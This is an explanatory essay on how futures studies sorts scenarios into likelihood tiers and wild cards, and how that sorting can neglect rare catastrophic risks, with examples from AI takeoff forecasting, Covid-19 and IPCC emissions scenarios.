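# Sorting future scenarios by likelihood, and what that does to rare catastrophic risks

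## How futures are sorted into possible, plausible and probable

Foresight, or futures studies, is the practice of describing several ways the future might go, so that governments, armies and companies can plan for more than one of them. Practitioners commonly sort these futures by likelihood into tiers such as probable, plausible and possible. They use a separate label, wild card, for an event they judge to have low probability and very large impact. The tiers are decades old and appear in military studies, health forecasts and government planning guides. They work less well for risks that matter mainly because of their severity, since an unlikely catastrophe may deserve more attention than a likelier, milder event.

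A scenario is a described course of future events used for thinking or planning. A scenario class is the set of all futures that share a stated feature, such as "AI progress accelerates". It is easier to give a probability to a class than to a single scenario, because each detail added to a scenario can only lower its chance of coming true. A likelihood tier is a named band in which someone places a scenario based on how likely they think it is.

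Severity is how much harm an outcome does if it happens. Expected loss is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. The tail of a probability distribution is its extreme, low-probability end, and for some risks it accounts for most of the expected loss. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of outcomes, so nobody can calculate the expected loss with much confidence.

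AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It is fast if it takes months or less, and slow if it takes years or decades. A fast takeoff is a good test of the tiers because the stakes could be very large and informed people disagree about how likely it is.

### From three classes to a cone

An early version of the scheme had three classes: possible, probable and preferable futures. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) lists *The Futures Field* (Amara, 1974) among the scheme's sources. By 1997 the sociologist Wendell Bell was using the same three classes to define the whole field of futures studies. He wrote that futurists should "discover or invent, examine or evaluate, and propose" such futures (quoted in Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller). Futurists also divide their work along these lines, with some exploring what is possible, some analysing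 what is probable and others working towards what they prefer.

In 1978, the Canadian futurist Norman Henchey added a fourth category of futures, the plausible (Hancock, 2019, *Future thinking can pay off*). Most of the later argument has been about that term.

The diagram came from the US Army War College, where the futurist Charles Taylor taught officers to use what he named the Cone of Plausibility. The tip of the cone is today, and the cone widens with time. Four leading trends (technological, political, economic and sociological) run through it, and each produces its own scenario. Taylor (1990) describes the officers' exercise in *Creating Strategic Visions*. Each officer picks one current trend from a list and researches it for several weeks, then projects its consequences, one after another, to a "focus plane", a slice through the cone at a chosen date, here 15 years ahead. The other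 students criticise the chain of reasoning.

*How to visualise futures studies concepts* (Gall, Vallet and Yannou, 2022) says the cone probably originated in the US Department of Defense in late 1986. This fits with *Alternative World Scenarios for a New Order of Nations* (Taylor, 1993), which mentions a 1986 Army study that used the same scenario design to think about stationing in 2020.

Taylor drew his wild cards outside the cone. These are disruptive or catastrophic events that would overwhelm most of the scenarios inside it, and his diagram's labels include a major war and a worldwide depression. He also recommended the cone to people who "confine their thoughts within the Cone", so the events with the largest consequences fall outside the space where the planning happens. He wrote that wild cards could dominate nearly every other trend, but the exercise he describes has no step for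 working through one.

Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold published the next version in a health-care journal in 1994, after a consultation for the World Health Organization. They laid the cone on its side, with time running left to right, and drew Henchey's four classes inside it. Joseph Voros adopted their diagram in 2000, when he was a foresight analyst at Swinburne University in Melbourne, and learned of Taylor's diagram only some years later. Voros's version is the one that spread, and Chambers, in *Around the future in eighty worlds*, credits him with popularising the cone and calls it ubiquitous in futures studies.

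The futures cone is widely used but has no standard form. Gall and colleagues compared 14 published cones on 11 characteristics and found that they varied on nine. All of them show time as a straight line and a range of futures that widens, and most separate levels of probability. One 1999 cone, made for health planners, marks the "most likely future" at a different spot from the extrapolated future.

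### Voros's definitions

The 2017 account has seven classes. An eighth, the predicted future that someone claims "will" happen, Voros tried for a while and gave up.

| Class | In ordinary words | What puts a future there |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | anything at all | It lies beyond the present moment, whether or not anyone has imagined it |
| Preposterous | "never" | People judge it ridiculous or impossible |
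| Possible | "might" happen | It depends on knowledge we do not have but might have someday |
| Plausible | "could" happen | Our current understanding of physical laws and social processes allows it |
| Probable | "likely to" happen | Current trends, often measured ones, lead to it |
| Projected | business as usual | It is the single default extrapolation from the past through the present |
| Preferable | "should" happen | Somebody's values favour it |

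Voros treats these classes as nested sets. The projected future lies inside the probable ones, the probable inside the plausible, the plausible inside the possible, and so on outward. Every probable future is therefore also plausible. In practice, though, people name a future by the narrowest class that fits, so someone who calls an event "plausible" usually means that it is plausible but not probable. Preferable futures are an exception to the nesting. They can fall in any of the other classes, because people can want anything from business as usual to the outlandish.

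Voros has moved the boundaries in his own work. *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios* (Voros, 2001) defines the possible as everything anyone could imagine, including futures that break accepted physical laws. He later added the preposterous as an outer ring because the old boundary did not seem wide enough, and because some people refused, at times vehemently, to entertain certain ideas. Hancock still uses the older, broader sense, in which the possible extends into science fiction. *We face alternative health futures* (Hancock, 2019) places hopes of instant cures for cancer in the implausible part of the possible.

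Voros treats all the classes as subjective judgements that people make at a particular moment. His usual example is the Moon landing. In 1961 the landing was merely possible, because the knowledge it required did not yet exist. Engineers created that knowledge during the decade, and the landing became plausible and then probable before it happened.

Voros adds wild cards to the set last. They have low probability by definition, so he places them outside the probable zone, in any of the classes beyond it. The 2001 primer gives an asteroid or comet striking the Earth as a plausible wild card and very fast interstellar travel as a possible one. Others are preposterous. Voros calls the wild cards that nobody has imagined yet the scariest of all, and suggests the name "scarlet splofflings" for them because nobody knows what those are.

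Taylor drew catastrophes outside the cone of plausibility. In Voros's scheme, by contrast, an asteroid impact is improbable but as plausible as next year's budget, because known physics allows both.

### Different tests for different tiers

Each ring of the cone is defined by a different test, although the cone looks like a single scale on which likelihood falls from the centre to the edge. A future that depends on something nobody has discovered is possible but not plausible. A future is probable if it follows from a trend. Whether it is preferable depends on values, not likelihood.

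A future can pass the test for probable while failing the test for plausible, even though the categories are supposed to be nested. For example, most people would call it very likely that the next 50 years will bring some important medical discovery that nobody can now describe. Yet such a discovery by definition depends on knowledge we do not possess, which would make it merely possible. Similarly, someone in 1961 who trusted the government's money and resolve could have thought a Moon landing likely while accepting that the know-how did not yet exist.

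The opposite case, in which a future fully passes the knowledge test but has a tiny probability, matters more for catastrophic risks. An asteroid impact is an example. Calling an event "plausible" means that a known mechanism could produce it, but leaves open whether the chance is one in three or one in a hundred million.

Futurists describe even the innermost ring in conflicting ways. Voros says that the projected future could be considered the most probable of the probable ones. Hancock recalls that Jim Dator, another senior figure in the field, used to say that the probable future is the least likely future. Both can be right, depending on what "business as usual" means. An exact continuation of today is unlikely because something always changes, but the whole class of futures that broadly resemble the present is far more likely. Planners often don't say which they mean.

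### Is plausibility a weak form of probability?

Practitioners have long disagreed about what "plausible" adds. One camp holds that plausibility is a separate standard from probability, and a better one for long-range work. They argue that assigning probabilities requires a full list of outcomes, and that this list will come from past experience, so it may leave out things the future contains. Asking whether a story is coherent, given how the world works, lets planners consider futures to which no one could honestly assign a probability.

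The other camp suspects that people who judge plausibility are actually judging probability. People find a story plausible after comparing it with what they already know, which is mostly what has happened before. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) collects the psychological evidence for this view, including a 2019 study by Walton and colleagues in which scenario planning participants judged plausibility by drawing on their own past experience.

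Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, think the dispute over whether to use plausibility or probability has itself done harm. They trace the history of both words, in general English and in scenario planning, and argue that the either/or stance has dominated the literature and even shaped the field's division into schools. They want planners to combine the two in more varied ways, though they call their findings tentative propositions. For instance, a planner might use plausibility to decide which stories to write, then assign rough probabilities to the broad classes those stories belong to.

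Five years later, Urueña (2019) reported in *Understanding "plausibility"* that there was still no consensus on what plausibility means or how to apply it, although writers on scenarios treat it as a necessary test.

Derbyshire and colleagues went beyond the literature and ran an experiment using Intuitive Logics, a popular method of scenario planning in which participants draw diagrams of the forces behind some outcome. At one stage, participants must name the two most extreme results that are still plausible. The word "plausible" is supposed to stretch their thinking beyond what "probable" would allow, and the experiment tested whether it does.

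The researchers recruited 264 people online, all with degrees, and showed each of them diagrams for two British topics, deaths from Covid-19 and house prices. Each participant saw the current figure (2,989 deaths a month in England, and a median house price of £264,244) and then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. The researchers asked for "surprising" values in a third of the design, "plausible" values in another third and "probable" values in the rest. Some diagrams were simple and others complex, but this made no significant difference.

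For house prices, the average gap between a participant's high and low values was £174,000 to £213,000 under "surprising", depending on the diagram, compared with £83,000 to £100,000 under "plausible" and £66,000 to £85,000 under "probable". The word "surprising" clearly widened participants' ranges, but "plausible" widened them only a little more than "probable" did. The researchers found no significant difference between "plausible" and "probable" for Covid-19 deaths, and a small one for house prices (p = 0.039, on what the reported figures imply was a one-sided test).

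The Covid-19 results are weaker than the headline finding suggests. "Surprising" gave wider ranges overall, but this was driven by people shown the simple diagram, whose answers varied enormously. With the complex diagram, the average range under "surprising" was about 10,100 deaths, slightly narrower than the 10,700 under "plausible". The participants were also not the domain experts who would normally attend a planning workshop. And the researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a modest difference between "plausible" and "probable". The experiment makes it hard to believe that the word "plausible" widens people's ranges much by itself, but it does not prove that plausibility and probability are the same idea.

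Voros calls a future plausible if current knowledge allows it, which is a yes-or-no question, whereas probability is a matter of degree. But users of the cone tend to treat plausibility as a degree of likelihood too. Alberta CoLab's *Cone of Plausibility*, a provincial government guide, tells groups to plot how far each scenario deviates from the future that seems probable. Distance from the centre then roughly represents unlikelihood, and "plausible" comes to mean "fairly likely". That meaning excludes unlikely but well-understood catastrophes such as an asteroid impact, which is plausible under Voros's definition because its mechanism is known.

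### Where a fast AI takeoff goes

Suppose two analysts, Ruth and Daniel, are deciding where to place a fast takeoff in the cone. They have read the same papers and accept the same spending figures, chip counts and test results for current AI systems.

Ruth reasons that AI systems that can do AI research would speed up the development of better AI systems, which would speed up the research again. She thinks this loop needs no new discoveries, so a fast takeoff could happen on our current understanding, and she classes it as plausible. Daniel accepts that the loop would exist, but he doubts that anyone knows how it could take a system from human level to far beyond it within months. Experiments take time and ideas get harder to find, so he suspects that a fast takeoff would first require some missing insight. Because that insight might turn up, he classes a fast takeoff as possible.

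They disagree about whether present knowledge covers a step that no one has yet taken, and past results cannot settle that. They have not disagreed about any observed fact.

Daniel and Ruth can put the scenario in different tiers even if they agree on the odds. Daniel may think there is a 5% chance that someone finds the missing insight and that it makes the loop work. Ruth may think the loop needs no new insight but would probably run into hardware shortages, and also arrive at 5%. Two people can also both write "plausible" when one means 1% and the other means 30%.

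Voros calls a future probable if it follows from current trends, but he does not say which trends. Ruth could call a fast takeoff probable if she extends a rising curve of AI performance through human level and sees it steepen. Daniel could call a slow one probable by extending the rising cost of each improvement, taken from the same records. Both can claim to follow the definition, because both extrapolate from current trends.

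The choice also determines whether a fast takeoff counts as a wild card. Daniel counts it as one because he thinks it is improbable and would have enormous effects. If Ruth moves it into the probable zone, it stops being a wild card, although its impact is unchanged.

A more precise question would remove some of the confusion. "Fast takeoff" helpfully names a class of scenarios rather than a single story, but it gives no date. The chance that takeoff will be fast, given that human-level AI has arrived, could be much higher than the chance of a fast takeoff by 2035. An analyst can consistently rate the conditional scenario as probable and the dated one as not probable. The tier names alone don't show which of the two questions the analyst answered.

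### Two events and two rankings

Even if everyone agreed on the tiers, there would still be the matter of severity. Consider two events over the same period.

Event A has a 50% chance of happening and would kill 1,000 people. Event B has a 0.1% chance of happening and would kill 10 million.

Voros gives no numerical cut-off for the probable, but A belongs there if anything does, and B belongs outside it. A planner who works inward-out, starting with the probable futures and moving on to the rest if time allows, deals with A first and may never reach B. The expected losses are:

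- A: 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 deaths
- B: 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 deaths

B's expected loss is 20 times A's, so B ranks first. It would still rank first if the 0.1% estimate of its probability were ten times too high. A would overtake B only if B's probability were below 1 in 20,000.

The reversal happens because sorting by tier uses probability and ignores severity. It also treats probability coarsely. A one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-billion chance can both fall outside the probable zone, but for an event that kills 10 million people, the first means an expected loss of a million deaths and the second one hundredth of a death. Calling B a wild card records that its impact is large but gives no way to compare it with A or with other wild cards.

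Ranking by expected loss also has problems. It requires a probability for B, and under deep uncertainty there may be no agreed probability. If some experts say one in a thousand and others one in a million, B's expected loss could be anywhere from 10,000 deaths to 10, and the ranking of A and B flips within that range. A ranking of losses also doesn't show how best to spend money. A cheap measure that halves the chance of A saves 250 lives in expectation, and if nobody can do anything about B, then A should get the budget. But these arguments are at least about the right quantities, and someone who doubts the ranking can see which figure to dispute.

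Voros's two accounts of the cone do not discuss the ranking of risks, but they suggest a reply. He means the cone to widen people's thinking. He dropped the predicted future from it because that category "tends to cloud the openness to possibilities", and he finds the classes most useful in reverse order, as a series of increasingly open questions that starts with the projected future. A group asked only what will happen in the next 12 months will give tame answers, but asking it what preposterously "impossible" things might happen gives it permission to be less tame. His primer treats choosing among the results as a separate step, in which decision-makers assess the options that foresight has supplied and set a direction.

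Nobody can include Event B in a calculation until somebody has thought of it, and the house-price results suggest that the wording of a question can change how far people are willing to look. Hancock similarly reports that people do not like to explore a future of decline or collapse, but find it plausible, "even quite likely", when someone asks them about it. The obstacle in that case was reluctance, which a diagram that emphasises the outer rings may help to overcome.

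Chambers counts risk analysis among the approaches that stem from the cone, alongside scenario development and planning backwards from a preferred future. Problems start when the results leave the workshop and reach officials, who will see words like "probable" and "possible" attached to the futures and naturally take them as advice about what to deal with first. Voros did not design the labels to set priorities, and they don't indicate how many people would die in each future.

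## Wild cards: lists of improbable, high-impact events

Wild cards are at the margins of the cone, but some futurists made them their main subject. Three institutes introduced the concept in 1992: BIPE Conseil in France, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies in Denmark and the Institute for the Future in the United States. They defined a wild card as a future event or development with a relatively low probability and a likely high impact on the conduct of business. The early work was mostly about companies, according to *Surprising Scenarios* (Hauptman and Steinmüller, 2018). The American futurist John Petersen later extended it to other areas.

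In 1994 the futurist John Rockfellow defined a wild card as an event with a probability of no more than 1 in 10 and an "inordinately high" impact, which he did not quantify. Bengston (2023) quotes this early and common definition in *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning*.

Petersen used a stricter definition in *Wild Cards* (2001), an article adapted from his book *Out of the Blue*. It lists four characteristics: a wild card is global in scope and directly affects the human condition; it can disrupt things for better or worse; no single institution, group or person can control it; and it moves fast. The article excludes world wars because at least the aggressor sees them coming. It also excludes the mass entry of women into the workforce in the 1950s because families and economies had time to adjust. Few twentieth-century events qualify, and according to the article, the 1929 stock market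 crash and the depression that followed were "probably the last."

Other writers define wild cards more loosely. Bengston includes the 1910 fire season in the western United States, which shaped American wildfire policy for decades but was hardly global. Hauptman and Steinmüller define low likelihood "at least as currently perceived by most people", so an event that specialists expect can still be a wild card for everyone else. In 2011 the futurist Oliver Markley built a typology on this difference between expert and popular opinion. As the futurist Andy Hines explains on his blog, AndyHinesight, Markley classified wild cards by credibility as well as probability and impact, which gave him four types. The first has a low probability, while the other three are highly probable and differ in whether non-experts believe in them. Hines liked the scheme but wondered whether "wild card" was still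 the right name for those three.

Petersen also devised an impact index for comparing wild cards. Its factors include the event's speed, reach and timing, how vulnerable the affected systems are, how uncertain the outcome is and how much opposition the event meets. Planners can use the index to roughly rank events as different as an asteroid strike and a currency collapse, which the label "wild card" alone doesn't let them do. But an event with twice the score won't necessarily kill twice as many people.

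### How an exercise runs

A group starts by collecting events. Bengston describes a study of European transport in which Hauptman and two colleagues scanned future-oriented publications, interviewed specialists and held brainstorming sessions. Others have drawn on fiction. The Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future ran a public writing competition on surprising futures, and its judges read 132 stories, which ranged from utopian to dystopian. A European Union project called iKNOW searched science fiction, and Hauptman and Steinmüller report that the ideas it found there were about as good as those from other sources.

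The next step is scoring. The transport researchers had experts choose 14 wild cards and rate each for likelihood over several periods, impact on each part of the sector, geographic reach and the importance of preparing for it. Another team presented 27 possible disruptions to Chinese online shopping to a Delphi panel, a group of experts who answer in rounds and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. Shaping Tomorrow, a foresight service, has groups pick the most important surprises and then classify them by Markley's types.

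High-scoring events may be studied further with a Futures Wheel, in which a group writes down an event's direct consequences, then the consequences of those, and so on. Bengston and two colleagues did this for abrupt climate change and found more than 200 effects, a few of which were wild cards themselves.

The next step is to look for early signs, which futurists call weak signals. These are small present-day changes that may hint at something larger. Tropical deforestation, for example, can indicate outbreaks of new infectious diseases. Mendonca, Cunha and colleagues (2004), in *Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation*, made weak signals the first component of a "wild card management system". Silva (2013), in *Wild Cards*, draws on earlier literature to explain that once someone has imagined a particular wild card, it is fairly easy to think of signs that would precede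 it, but a sign not tied to an imagined event doesn't point to anything. Monitoring is therefore limited by the quality of the list.

Last, the group chooses responses, which Bengston bases on how detectable the event is. He advises planners to monitor the wild cards that are "in plain sight" to experts, and to use games, fiction and scenarios to find the ones "on the horizon", which give few clear warnings. For events nobody can foresee, he recommends general resilience: diversity, parts that keep working when others fail, and quick feedback when something goes wrong. Petersen has a further class, "too big to let happen", for events that threaten the planet's ability to support advanced life. Resilience is little help against these, so the effort has to go into prevention.

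One reader of Hines's blog objected that once somebody has identified a wild card and assessed its probability and impact, it is no longer a wild card but a risk to monitor and mitigate like any other. That seems right, and it would be a good result, but many events are never assessed. Bengston cites Matthew Ridgway, a future American general, who in 1940 wrote a war game about a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. His fellow officers refused to play it because they considered the attack "so improbable that it did not constitute a proper basis for maneuver". Japan carried out such an attack the following year.

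### What became of the 1990s entries

Petersen's book first appeared in 1997, so some of its entries have had more than a quarter of a century to come true.

The global epidemic is the obvious candidate for an entry that has come true. Covid-19 was global and fast, but it killed well under 1% of the world's people, and the entry describes an epidemic that decimates "a major part of the population". Whether Covid-19 counts depends on how strictly one reads the entry.

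The entry on artificial intelligence is harder to judge. It describes a narrowing gap between humans and machines as computers "increasingly possess attributes of sentient beings". Computers now hold conversations and write software, so the gap has narrowed, but the entry doesn't specify how narrow it has to get. Solar power has become far cheaper, but it is not the unlimited energy source that the energy entry expects from a scientific breakthrough. Factories do not build ordinary goods molecule by molecule, and nobody has found irrefutable evidence of extraterrestrial life. An entry on Africa's "rapid transition" allows for either anarchy or prosperity, so it is hard to say what would count as a miss.

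None of this measures calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for instance, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, but these entries have no probabilities and most have no deadline.

Adding probabilities to wild-card lists would be of limited help. Suppose a list has 30 independent events, each with a stated probability of 5% over some period, and exactly one happens. The chance of that result is 34% if the stated probability is correct and 33% if the true figure is only 2%. The result therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one figure to the other, although the expected losses differ by a factor of two and a half. Telling them apart would take many lists, or very long ones.

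### Thirty improbable events

Calling the same imaginary list "improbable" as a whole is misleading, because at least one of its 30 events will probably happen. Each event has a 95% chance of not happening, so the chance that none of them happens is 0.95^30, or about 21%. That leaves a 79% chance of at least one, and the chance of two or more is about 45%. If each event had a 10% chance of happening, which is Rockfellow's ceiling, the chance of at least one would rise to 96%.

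A planner who correctly judges every event on a list unlikely can thus still be wrong to expect that none will happen. Research World's *What Next?* makes this point informally with a list of hopeful wild cards, including safe fusion power and a cure for cancer. Many people would be surprised to see even one within five years, but most can imagine at least one within ten. Petersen likewise gives each event low odds but sees a "significant likelihood" of a whole series of them. Bengston cites research suggesting that people consistently underestimate how often wild cards occur overall.

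Real events aren't independent, and Petersen stresses that one wild card can set off others. If each event still has a 5% probability but the events tend to happen together, the chance of at least one falls. In the extreme case, where either all 30 happen or none does, that chance is 5%. The expected number of events is still 1.5, but they are concentrated in a few periods. For a hospital system or a food supply, that could be much worse than the same number of disasters spread out.

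The 79% also doesn't show which event will happen. It is a reason to keep reserves that would be useful in many emergencies, but not to spend money on preparing for any particular event on the list.

### Hiltunen's objection, and Covid-19

Several of Petersen's entries describe slow processes, although wild cards are supposed to happen fast. Water scarcity is "increasing", for example, and machines "increasingly" gain human attributes. Hiltunen (2006), in *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?*, compared definitions of the term with the examples that authors gave, and found throughout the literature that the examples often did not fit. She proposed dividing changes by speed into wild cards and gradual changes. Many supposed wild cards are gradual changes that surprised people because nobody was watching.

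The distinction matters because a gradual change leaves time to react. If a company blames its troubles on a wild card when the change took 15 years, it will look for better ways to absorb shocks instead of having someone read the figures. According to AndyHinesight, the University of Houston's foresight programme accepts the distinction and thinks the charge of blindness is fair.

Covid-19 is a good test of what counts as a wild card. It developed fast enough to qualify, since the first reports of a cluster of cases came at the end of December 2019 and the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Bengston notes that Hiltunen does not require a wild card to be improbable. By her standard, Covid-19 was a real wild card, even though some of the conditions behind it, such as deforestation and air travel, had built up over decades.

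By the older standard, the pandemic's status as a wild card is much less clear. Bengston calls it "a low probability event" and later a prime example of a wild card in plain sight, because experts had warned for years that a pandemic was inevitable. British planners had also long included pandemic influenza on their national risk register.

Both descriptions can be true, because the probability depends on the period and on what one counts. Influenza pandemics occurred in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Four in about a century is roughly 4% a year, which is well below Rockfellow's ceiling, but about one in three over ten years, which is far above it. A planner in 2019 who counted only pandemics as deadly as the one in 1918 would have had a single case, or about 1% a year and just under 10% a decade. These are crude estimates from a handful of events, but they show that a pandemic could count as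 a wild card in an annual budget and as a fairly ordinary prospect in a ten-year plan.

The emergence of a new coronavirus in late 2019 was improbable, as any detailed scenario is, but a pandemic of some kind was not. Hiltunen's objection therefore only partly explains the failure over Covid-19. People had overlooked some gradual changes, but they had also neglected a kind of sudden event that recurs every few decades.

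### Why the probabilities are poor

Past pandemics can be counted, but some rare events have almost no precedents. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* (Goodwin and Wright, 2010) examines how to anticipate such events. A rare event can still have a known probability. For example, a given set of numbers in the British national lottery of the time had a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of being drawn, which can be calculated exactly. With a reliable probability, however small, decision-makers can judge sensibly how much to spend on an event. Goodwin and Wright identify six reasons why decision-makers usually don't have a reliable probability for rare events.

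The first two concern the reference class, the set of similar past events a forecaster uses to calculate a frequency. It may be too small, or empty, as it is for the Gulf Stream stopping within 20 years. Or it may be out of date, or cover too short a period to include any extremes, in which case the worst events look impossible because they haven't happened yet.

A forecaster can also choose the wrong statistical model. Many financial models assumed that changes in share prices follow a normal distribution, which has very thin tails. Under that assumption, a fall of 20 standard deviations, like the Black Monday crash, should happen once in several billion lifetimes of the universe, a figure Goodwin and Wright take from Nassim Taleb.

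Fourth, forecasters mistake correlations for causes, or rely on a cause that operates only under past conditions. Fifth, human judgement is biased. People overrate events that are easy to recall and may treat events outside living memory as impossible. They also misjudge combined probabilities. If each of 100 components has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is about 1 in 38,000, but people's estimates stay too close to 90%. The last cause is frame blindness, in which forecasters predict the wrong thing because they keep to one habitual view of the problem. For example, a firm may track its competitors closely but miss a technology from another industry that destroys its market.

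Goodwin and Wright then check eight methods against these causes. Every method helps with something, and none deals with all six.

| Method | What it can offer | Main weakness with rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecasting | Handles large amounts of data without human bias | Past data contain few extremes, or none |
| Expert judgement | May beat statistics when data are sparse | Experts get almost no feedback from which to learn |
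| Decomposed judgement | Splits a rare event into more common steps | The forecaster's present beliefs determine the steps |
| Structured analogies | Makes the best use of a few past cases | Draws attention away from events without precedent |
| Adjusted statistical forecasts | Lets people correct a model for a special event they foresee | People step in too often and misjudge the size of the correction |
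| Delphi | Panellists can challenge one another's reasons | Most panels exchange only numbers |
| Prediction markets | React fast to news and average out individual errors | Somebody must think of the event before anyone can trade on it |
| Scenario planning | Follows causes beyond the record of past cases | Current worries shape the stories, and vivid detail makes them too convincing |

Decomposition is the most tempting of these for catastrophes because it yields a number. An analyst estimates the chance of each step towards disaster, given the steps before it, and multiplies. But the errors multiply too, so if the analyst puts each of three steps at a third of its true probability, the final answer is 27 times too low. The estimate also leaves out any route to the disaster that the analyst hasn't thought of.

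Scenario planning avoids this difficulty by not assigning probabilities, but its scenarios can still miss the important event. One of the two authors ran a scenario workshop for the mortgage business of a large European bank only months before the collapse of American sub-prime lending (loans to riskier borrowers). The directors showed no awareness of anything that could lead to such a collapse, and the bank was considering increasing its own sub-prime exposure.

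Goodwin and Wright suggest that an organisation can protect itself against bad surprises while staying open to good ones. For example, it can hold spare capital, or prefer projects that it can scale down or insure, or that diversify its business. Engineers similarly design buildings to withstand earthquakes that may never happen.

The other remedy is to make people challenge their own thinking. In devil's advocacy, one part of a group makes a proposal and another part attacks it. In dialectical inquiry, two subgroups develop opposing plans and then debate the assumptions behind them. Goodwin and Wright want to build such conflict into Delphi panels and scenario workshops, for instance by asking one panellist to supply very different forecasts and criticise everyone else's reasons. The evidence they cite is modest. In one experiment, people who used the two techniques rated their recommendations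 more highly than people who reached a consensus through discussion, but these ratings don't show whether the techniques help people foresee a crisis.

Protection looks like the stronger remedy because it can work against an event nobody has named. But it still requires probabilities, because how much capital to leave idle depends on how likely and how bad the losses are. Some crisis specialists advise organisations to prepare for a portfolio of crises, but Goodwin and Wright point out that the literature contains neither an assessment of the cost nor a systematic way for managers to rank the crises. Spare capital and insurance also can't do much about a disaster from which there is no recovery.

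### Recent practice

Government foresight now often includes events that aren't improbable, and rates likelihood and impact separately. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, rated 35 possible disruptions this way in *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024). Its entry on AI, "Artificial intelligence runs wild", ranked in the top ten for likelihood and impact combined. Separate ratings are an improvement on a single row of tiers because they keep unlikely disruptions with severe effects visible.

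The combined score is no substitute for an expected loss, because one step on a rating scale may represent a doubling of probability or harm, or a hundredfold increase. The entry describes AI spreading faster than society can understand or regulate it, which could happen without a rapid jump to far more capable systems. Its rating is therefore not the Canadian government's estimate of a fast takeoff, which the raters were not asked to assess.

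Wild cards in their older sense still have supporters. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that projecting trends forward is no longer enough because shocks have become more common. It proposes that planners consider scenarios for the next few years, including a solar flare that wipes out satellite communications, a large accident in synthetic biology and quantum computers that break today's encryption. The article gives no odds for any of them because its aim is to improve recovery from shocks in general.

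Its most useful suggestion is to ask what an organisation would regret not having done. If the same measure would help in many wild cards, it is probably worth taking. Backup communications would help after a solar flare, a cyberattack or a war, so a planner can justify them without estimating how likely each one is. The choice is harder when a measure is expensive and protects against only one catastrophe. The organisation would regret not having taken it if that catastrophe came, but the same is true for every other catastrophe on the list, so the planner needs some idea of the odds.

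## Climate assessment: scenarios without probabilities and a category for severe outcomes

Climate scientists have argued for 25 years about how much planners need to know about the likelihood of different futures. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, attaches percentage bands to many statements about the physical climate, but gives no probabilities for the emissions scenarios on which those statements often depend. Since 2021 it has also had a separate category for severe outcomes that do not fit well into the bands.

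### Forty scenarios and no odds

In 2000 the IPCC published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, with 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Modellers produced them with six computer models, using different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. The report argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios, and that none was "central" or a "best guess". One reason it gave was that modellers leave out things they don't know about, and nobody can quantify the uncertainty this creates.

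The IPCC's next assessment combined these scenarios with climate models and projected 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming between 1990 and 2100. This range had no probabilities either, so readers could not tell how likely warming of 5.8°C was.

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001), Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected to scenarios without probabilities. According to the paper's summary, we must assess how likely global warming is before we can combat it. Schneider thought that readers who weren't given probabilities would make up their own without the experts' knowledge, either by picking a scenario arbitrarily or by treating all of them as equally likely.

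Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied two months later, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, that researchers should study all potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Both had worked on the 2000 scenarios. They argued that social choices do not have probabilities as physical quantities do. Scientists can repeat measurements of a physical system, but the century ahead will happen only once, and its emissions depend on decisions people have not yet made.

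The IPCC (2007) later summarised the dispute. Its lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was accepted widely enough to pass review. Other researchers had assigned them anyway. One group put the 90% range for warming at 1.1 to 4.5°C. Wigley and Raper got 1.7 to 4.9°C by treating the emissions scenarios as equally likely, as Schneider had said users would.

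Whether emissions are a choice or a risk depends on who is making the decision. A government negotiating a climate treaty can influence emissions, so a forecast that treated its decision as a random event would be of little use to it. An engineer designing a flood barrier for Rotterdam has almost no influence on how much fossil fuel China, India and the United States burn over the next 80 years, so she has to treat their choices as part of the hazard when she decides how high to build. Grubler and Nakicenovic's objection is a good reason to doubt any precise probability, but she will still have to act on a rough one, even if she never states it.

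### What RCP8.5 was for

The best-known case of users assigning their own likelihood to a scenario is RCP8.5, one of four "representative concentration pathways" that describe how greenhouse gas concentrations could change. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human influence would add to the climate system by 2100.

*Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a post on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, describes how the pathways came about. In 2007 the IPCC wanted a set that spanned the published literature, but the energy modellers didn't have time to start from scratch. They first chose a few pathways that covered 99% of published scenarios, so that climate modellers could begin their work, and left the social and economic stories for later.

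RCP8.5 had the highest emissions in that set. Its designers called it a "very high baseline emission scenario", according to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*. A baseline scenario assumes no further climate policy. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), put it at around the 90th percentile of the baselines then available. In the scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100, coal use rises fivefold, and people turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short.

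Ranking at the 90th percentile of published scenarios does not mean that a scenario has a 10% chance of occurring. Modellers write scenarios to explore particular questions, and one team may publish many versions of a single idea. If a team added 50 high-coal runs to the literature, RCP8.5 would drop to a lower percentile without any change in how likely the world is to burn that much coal.

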